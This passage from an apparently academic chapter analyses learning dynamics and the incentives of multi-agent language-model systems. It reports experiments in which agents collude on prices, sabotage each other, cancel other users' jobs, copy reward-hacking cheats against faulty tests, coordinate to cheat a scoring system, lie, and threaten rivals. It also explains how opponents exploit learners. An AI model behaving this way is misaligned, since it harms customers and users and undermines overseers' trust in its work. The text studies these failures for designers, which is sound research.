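Without the charge, an agent using this rule complies at most once. The first time it complies, its regret for over-requesting becomes positive and stays positive. Shoham and colleagues criticise low regret because it amounts to constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the agent's influence on those moves. Against a partner that retaliates permanently, an agent that always over-requests gets 1 an hour and has no regret, since complying in those same hours would have earned 0. It would have earned 3 an hour by complying from the start.

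No learning rule can overcome this completely. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two opponents, one that cooperates forever only if the learner starts by cooperating, and another that does so only if the learner starts by defecting. The learner has to make its first move before it can know which one it faces.

If all agents have low regret, the overall record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because no agent could have gained much by committing to a single option in advance. The agents may still keep changing their behaviour indefinitely. The record can also contain obvious mistakes. In Roth's three-action example, agents that always follow the shared signal have no regret, but whenever they play C, they would have earned 1.1 more by playing A.

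Swap regret measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing each option, in every round where it was chosen, with the best single alternative for those rounds. If all agents have low swap regret, the record of their choices approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to convert any low-regret rule into one with low swap regret by running a separate copy of the rule for each option.

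### Why learning can miss Nash equilibrium

The run in the queue ended in a Nash equilibrium, but simple learning rules can't guarantee this in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule that adjusts strategies smoothly from their current values is sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on everyone's behaviour and its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs.

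In one example, three agents sit in a circle and choose between two options. Each gets 1 if its choice differs from the next agent's, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each option half the time. Suppose agent 1 drifts to choosing one option 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. This would be the equilibrium of a slightly different game in which only agent 3's payoffs have changed, so agents using a rule that always finds the equilibrium would have to stay there. Agent 1 has the same payoffs and sees the same behaviour in both games, so it must also stay put in the original game and leave its drift uncorrected. The same reasoning applies to the other two agents, but the agents can return to equilibrium after every small disturbance only if at least one of them corrects its own drift.

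Uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibrium in special classes of games, including two-player games with opposed interests. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that search at random. In regret testing, which Young describes, an agent picks a random mix of options and plays it for a long stretch. It keeps the mix if its regret was small and otherwise draws a new one. With suitable settings, two such agents spend almost all their time near a Nash equilibrium, but only because they eventually find one by chance. A designer therefore can't assume that learning agents will reach a particular Nash equilibrium.

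### How an opponent profits from a learner

Low regret does not protect an agent from an opponent that plans around its learning. Shoham and colleagues give a simple example of teaching, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row agent whatever the column agent plays, so the only equilibrium is Down and Left, where the row agent gets 2 and the column agent gets 1. But if the column agent is a learner, the row agent can play Up slightly more than a third of the time. The learner then finds that Right gives it a higher average payoff and switches to it. The row agent's average payoff rises to almost 3.67, and the learner's falls to about 0.67.

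The most an agent can earn by publicly committing to a mix of options, to which the other then responds as well as it can, is its Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any low-regret learner that has no dominated options. If the learner has only two options, the opponent can't do substantially better than that. With three, it sometimes can. The following table is based on their example, with the opponent's payoff first:

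| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose it instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that nearly always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far, as several popular low-regret rules do. After the first 500 rounds, Left has a total of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. Left's total then drops by 1 a round and falls below Right's after about 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total needs all 500 remaining rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each of them, or about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

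The learner earns about 0 in total, and no single option played in every round would have earned more, so its regret is close to zero. Its swap regret is about 450, because Middle would have earned 1 each time the learner played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that when a learner has low swap regret, any opponent can earn at most roughly the opponent's own Stackelberg value. A company that deploys a learner among unfamiliar agents should therefore prefer a rule with low swap regret, although the teaching example shows that even the Stackelberg outcome can leave the learner worse off.

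The danger is much smaller when the agents' interests are exactly opposed, because the learner's regret then limits the opponent's extra payoff. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, show that an opponent that knows the learner's rule can still gain an extra total payoff that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100, or 0.01 a round. They also found that noise in the feedback does not, in general, protect the learner.

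Outside such games, finding the best way to manipulate a learner can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff in every game. But a learner can still be exploited when a good plan is simple, as in the example, where the plan needed only one switch at half-time. Keeping the learner's payoffs secret may protect it more. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), an opponent that doesn't know those payoffs, and knows only that the learner's regret is low, can't reliably steer it to the Stackelberg outcome. But many companies use the same published learning rules, and their payoffs may be easy to guess.

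The analyst can test for manipulation with the same methods used for fixed strategies by treating the learner's memory as part of the state. For a learner like the one above, that memory is the running totals for its options. A trained deviator should play through the whole learning process many times, because it can't discover that its early moves change the learner's later ones if it faces only a frozen copy of the learner.

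### Learners in social dilemmas

Independent learners can also make each other worse off without any manipulation. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a small grid world. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Each learned from its own rewards and treated the other as part of the environment. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to attack when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game but more cooperative in a hunting game that rewarded joint captures.

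Piche and colleagues found the same tendency in language models in 2025, when standard reinforcement learning turned fairly cooperative models greedy. The method that kept their models cooperative belongs to a family called opponent shaping. An ordinary learner improves its strategy on the assumption that the other agent's strategy stays as it is. A shaping agent takes into account that the other agent is learning too. The first well-known version, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the agent's usual objective $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ with

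$$V_1\left(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' adjustable parameters, and the added term is the other agent's expected next learning step. In the repeated queue, if one agent complies after the other complies and over-requests after the other over-requests, the other's next learning step moves it towards compliance. A shaping agent's update takes this effect into account, unlike an ordinary learner's. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two shaping agents learned a strategy close to tit for tat.

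Piche and colleagues used a later method, advantage alignment, which avoids calculating the other agent's learning step. It multiplies how much better than expected the interaction has gone for the agent so far by how much the agent's current action helps the other. The agent thus learns to help a partner that has treated it well and to hurt one that has treated it badly.

The same ability can be used to exploit other agents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained language-model agents to influence how other language models learned. In competitive games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agents steered ordinary learners into outcomes that favoured the shapers. In cooperative games, shaping improved the results for both agents. An owner whose agent faces ordinary learners therefore has a reason to install a shaper, so ordinary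 learning is not a stable rule to prescribe in those games.

The outcome is less bleak when all the agents try to shape each other's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis and colleagues, 2026) trained agents against a varied set of partners, so that they learned to adapt to a new partner within a single game. This made them open to extortion, but as each agent tried to extort the other, they ended up cooperating. The result doesn't establish a learning equilibrium, because the trained agents could still be vulnerable to a rule that none of their partners used.

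### Algorithms that learn high prices

Learning agents sometimes find a stable way to cooperate that harms people outside the game. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers whose algorithms set prices in each period based on the previous period's prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. They were not instructed to collude and could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of periods or more, they usually settled on prices that earned them most of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

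To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm then cut its price too, and prices climbed back over several periods. The price war typically cost the first seller more than it had gained from its cut. The algorithms had learned a milder form of the retaliation that can sustain compliance in the queue. In an incentive analysis of the sellers alone, the system would count as stable because neither seller would gain much, if anything, by deviating. That analysis leaves out customers' losses because customers don't set prices, so the designer has to count those losses separately when deciding whether an equilibrium is acceptable.

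The long training period is a reason to doubt that sellers would learn this way in a live market, but there is some evidence from real prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted them. This fits algorithms that learned not to compete, although the researchers had to infer adoption from the price data. Language-model agents may not need long training, and some Claude agents have coordinated prices in simulated markets.

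Banning retaliation would not be enough to keep prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller that uses any low-regret rule and a competitor that then sets prices for its own profit. The competitor can earn a good profit by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution of mostly high prices. The learner earns most by pricing slightly below those high prices and learns to do so, so customers pay nearly the monopoly price. Neither seller threatens the other, and each pursues its own profit. As in Deng and colleagues' example, the competitor profits from a predictable learner, but here the learner also benefits, at the customers' expense.

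Repeated pricing also has many equilibria, some with low prices and some with high ones, so it matters which a learning rule favours. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves a selection rule for the learning process it studies.

Regulators can't usually inspect a seller's algorithm, but they may be able to obtain its records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators use those records to estimate a form of swap regret. A seller that keeps its price high when it could have earned more by undercutting has high regret, whatever its reason. If every seller has low swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, which in simple models of price competition means prices close to cost. The test requires an estimate of how many customers the seller would have won at other prices. It could also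 flag a seller that is merely bad at setting prices, since poor learning and collusion can produce the same regret.

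## Whether language-model agents deviate when it pays

Reinforcement learning keeps moving an agent towards higher payoffs while training continues. A language model has usually finished training before it enters a multi-agent system, and the payoff described in its prompt influences its behaviour alongside everything else it has learned. It may comply when deviating would raise its payoff, or deviate when it gains nothing, and incentive analysis would mispredict its behaviour in both cases.

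A direct test needs a rule the agents know, a payoff they are trying to raise, and a measurement of how much they gain by breaking the rule. The contract game between a caterer and a customer had all three, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 6% by withholding the final payment. Most other recent experiments lack at least one, so their results need some interpretation.

### Prices, a job queue and a contested codebase

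Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with agents running Claude models. In one, a pricing game, three to eight sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. Undercutting is profitable in a single round. If three sellers with costs of 10 share 90 customers at a price of 16, each earns 180. If one of them cuts its price to 15.99, it gets all the customers and earns about 539.

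The agents did not take that gain. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

High prices don't count against payoff maximisation, because they can be an equilibrium when sellers meet repeatedly. The Q-learning sellers took far longer to reach high prices, but a forced price cut confirmed that retaliation kept prices high. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, so its agents may have feared a price war or may just have been inclined to get along. One agent argued in its first message that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, which supports the first explanation. A regulator would prescribe competition, and by that standard these agents deviated and profited by doing so.

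Although the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. As in the shared queue, copies that defect together end up worse off than if they had all complied.

Another experiment closely resembles the shared queue. Agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that asks less often than the others probably gets fewer slots, so flooding the queue may have been each agent's best response. Anthropic attributes the flooding to similar agents making the same decision at the same time, and both explanations could be true. Anthropic mentions no rule limiting requests, so we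 can't tell from the experiment whether the agents would have broken one.

Anthropic also gave agents incompatible orders. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each model was tested in 120 episodes of up to four hours. Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, for example by stopping processes and disabling accounts.

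With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, where all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce can also mean that an agent abandons its user's order. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents conceded to it. Payoffs might still explain why the agents agreed to a contest, because a one-in-three chance of completing the order was better than none if the alternative was endless sabotage.

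### One agent for each user

The users in the codebase experiment wanted incompatible things, but more often users want different shares of something that could serve most of them reasonably well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement.

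In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents tried to get code merged before a release deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the value achieved as a share of the best possible or, for the clinic, the share of urgent patients seen in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment:

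| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, the teams sharing a budget reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

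Selfishness explains little of these gaps, though they resemble a price of anarchy. In budget teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something at some point in the run. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. An agent that never submits a job gets nothing for its user, so no payoff maximiser would behave like this. At the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a waiting-list place or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told them to book a same-day visit, act on anything they heard about a patient and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, although nobody's payoff had changed. Both figures are higher than those for a single agent without these instructions.

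The closest behaviour to a deviation was an agent cancelling or shrinking another user's jobs without asking. In the budget setting, agents running the GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, but only a better result for the interfering agent's own user would count as a gain from deviating.

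Personal assistants filling a shared food order or booking also overrode one user's explicit request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Poor coordination was again part of the problem. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message reached its context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, the agents respected the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in an unchanged rerun.

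Agents can fail to pool what they know even when they all want the same thing. In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running other models managed 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. No agent gained by keeping quiet, so payments or sanctions to stop agents from withholding facts for their own gain would have addressed the wrong problem.

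### Cheating that spreads through a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents an explicit rule and a reason to break it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. In most of the experiments, an automatic check accepted whatever passed the visible tests, so an agent could get its work accepted only by cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

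When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty team record and no such sentence. Agents learned from the sentence what cheating would earn, but the rule and the check stayed the same. A payoff maximiser would respond to that information.

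Agents cheated even more after seeing that a teammate had got away with it. The table shows the share that cheated in groups of 78, by the number of accepted cheats in the team's shared record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

By contrast, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. This is strong evidence that the model is disposed to follow the rule, though zero cheats in 84 trials is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%.

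An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating works, showing how to do it, or suggesting that the team allows it. Vaid favours the last explanation, and agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. But the effect of permission is hard to separate from the effect of payoffs, because the agent also learns that the system is unlikely to catch cheating.

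The experiments with rejected cheats are more informative. In one, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An agent that expected the same treatment would gain nothing by cheating, so many of these agents seem to have copied the method with little regard for its result. They may also have expected to lose little by cheating, since correct code failed the test too. Either way, publicising a punishment deterred far fewer agents than a standard model of deterrence would predict.

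Warnings from an honest agent sometimes reduced cheating, even though they changed nobody's payoff. When agents could see a cheat that wasn't labelled as one, 54 of 84 cheated, and a warning in the team chat reduced this to 18. In a test with more teammates, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

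Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. This resembles the spread of over-requesting among companies that copy each other's agents, except that here the agents copied within a few rounds and didn't need to see anyone profit.

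The habit of cheating was less durable than that comparison suggests. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context may therefore reduce cheating. All of these results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

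### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents have deviated to help other agents, at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tasks found a way to communicate and began working together to find ways to cheat the scoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group. In a number of cases, they crashed or ended their own runs.

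Many of these agents had little to lose. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves, and agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were running out of budget. Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and sacrificing its run for an experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain one in total. The agent would accept this if it gave another agent's success at least a fiftieth of the weight it gave its own. In the shared queue, an agent complies out of concern for the other company only if that weight is at least two thirds. Giving up a nearly worthless run is therefore weak evidence that an agent would pass up a large gain for itself.

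In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin describes an agent that doubted that giving up its remaining time was worthwhile, but did so after others repeatedly urged it to. He suggests three possible causes: training that makes models agreeable, human texts full of cooperation and sacrifice, and training that rewards agents for a shared result. The cause matters to a designer because an agent that gives way out of agreeableness would presumably give way to a rival as well.

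METR's cases come from agents that had joined the group, so we can't use them to estimate how common such behaviour is. The agents were loyal to each other and worked together to break the rules of the test. Their sacrifices did not serve the people running the system, so a designer would have to treat their cooperation as a deviation by a coalition.

### What changes the behaviour

A few lines in a prompt can determine whether agents play an equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running Gemini Pro divide a resource by bidding. Each agent got a share proportional to its bid $x_i$ and paid the bid. With two agents that value the whole resource at 2, agent 1's payoff is

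$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1$$

In the only equilibrium of a single round, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. But an agent whose opponent bids 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35 and earning 1.21, so it gains about 0.31 by deviating from the low bid.

Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff converged to the equilibrium. Agents instructed to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In a third prompt, agents were told that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the other agent, and punish exploitation. In three successive runs of ten rounds with this prompt, two agents cut their bids and settled close to the best joint outcome.

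These agents cooperated even though the game had a known last round, which in theory should have made them bid 0.5 throughout. But the prompt had all but instructed them to cooperate. Yao and colleagues also found that larger groups didn't get near the best outcome when each agent could see only the total of the bids, and that the agents' written reasoning gave less weight to the joint payoff as the last round approached. By thinking ahead, the agents thus saw both the benefit of cooperating and when it would stop benefiting them. Fairness was also central to their reasoning, and they often assumed that the others had the same payoffs as they did.

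Newer models are more cooperative in some settings, as the codebase experiment shows, but there is no general trend. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. The teams often behaved less safely, and more capable models did not consistently narrow the gap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to explain problems away or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Appointing one agent to look after safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but having agents criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

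Changes in training can greatly affect how agents behave. In Vending-Bench Arena, models compete by running simulated vending-machine businesses. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, when running these businesses, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

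The second kind of training was sensibly meant to make the agent harder to exploit, and so a better negotiator, but it apparently helped to produce an agent that exploits others. Training for cooperation carries a different risk. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made the agents in the July incident more willing to defer to the group.

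### Can dispositions replace incentives?

The best argument for relying on agents' dispositions is that some agents don't take a gain that is available to them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a method in plain view that would have got its code accepted. Opus 5 didn't cancel other users' jobs, though it could have. Neither model needed a payment or threat to hold back. Where teams did badly, a clearer procedure, a leader or a rule about reading messages often fixed the problem without changing anyone's payoff. If most failures can be fixed this way, a designer would do better to choose a good model and write good instructions than to calculate deviation gains.

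Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings and found behaviour consistent with regard for other agents' welfare, most of all in Claude Opus 4.8. They call this apparent regard because a model may help another for some other reason. In Opus 4.8, it was stronger when helping required less sacrifice. A payoff maximiser with some concern for others would behave the same way, so Opus 4.8 may be weighing other agents' welfare against its own payoff.

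But Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more regard for agents from their own model family than for others, so knowing that an agent tends to cooperate is not enough to predict whom it will cooperate with, or against. Favoring its own family could help a team of copies work well together, but it could also make one copy reluctant to report another.

Agents' dispositions look much less secure once someone has a reason to change them. Owners can change them with a prompt. In the four-player game based on *Risk*, agents won more often when told to deceive where necessary, though perhaps partly because they also played more assertively. Rivals can change them by example, as the cheats that were accepted in Vaid's work did, or by exploiting trust. Anthropic had models make decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still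 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Further training can also change dispositions, as when reinforcement learning made Piche and colleagues' fairly cooperative models greedy.

Competition also favors greedy models. If companies in the shared queue copy whichever agent earns more, they all end up with greedy ones. An owner gains most from switching to a greedy agent when the other companies' agents are all disposed to comply. The gain is then 2 an hour, compared with 1 when all the others over-request.

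Good behaviour in one team of agents doesn't guarantee it in another, either. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's own experiments, the Claude model was the one that never copied. The two sets of experiments used different model versions and tasks, and a designer can't know in advance which result will apply.

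On balance, the evidence supports relying on agents' dispositions only where one organisation chooses the models, writes the prompts and controls updates. That organisation should still retest after every change of model. In an open system, the designer can't choose the other agents, and their owners have a reason to pick the ones that earn more. Incentive analysis is safer there, even if most agents currently behave better than it predicts.

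### When equilibrium is a good forecast

Equilibrium predicted these agents' behaviour best when the payoff was explicit, the horizon was short and the profitable action was easy to find. The Gemini agents told to maximise one round's payoff are the clearest example. Models also mostly defected in CoopEval's single games. Equilibrium is a good predictor of how agents will eventually behave if their owners keep training each agent on its own payoff, or keep switching to whichever model earns more.

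Incentive analysis predicted behavior poorly when agents did nothing, missed a message or copied a cheat that had just failed. It also doesn't narrow down the outcome enough when a game has many equilibria. From theory alone, Anthropic couldn't have predicted whether its sellers would settle on high or low prices, or that they would agree on minimum prices by the third round.

A designer can find out which case applies by varying only the payoff for deviating. The operator of the shared queue could test each candidate agent with payoffs of 3.5, 5 and 8 for over-requesting against a complier, keeping the payoff for compliance at 3. The operator should repeat the test with an owner's prompt that demands the highest possible output, and again after the agent has seen another company over-request successfully. If over-requesting becomes more common as its payoff rises, the agent is responding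 to incentives and a large enough charge should deter it. If the agent over-requests equally often at every payoff, a charge probably won't change its behaviour, and the operator should have the scheduler refuse inflated requests instead.
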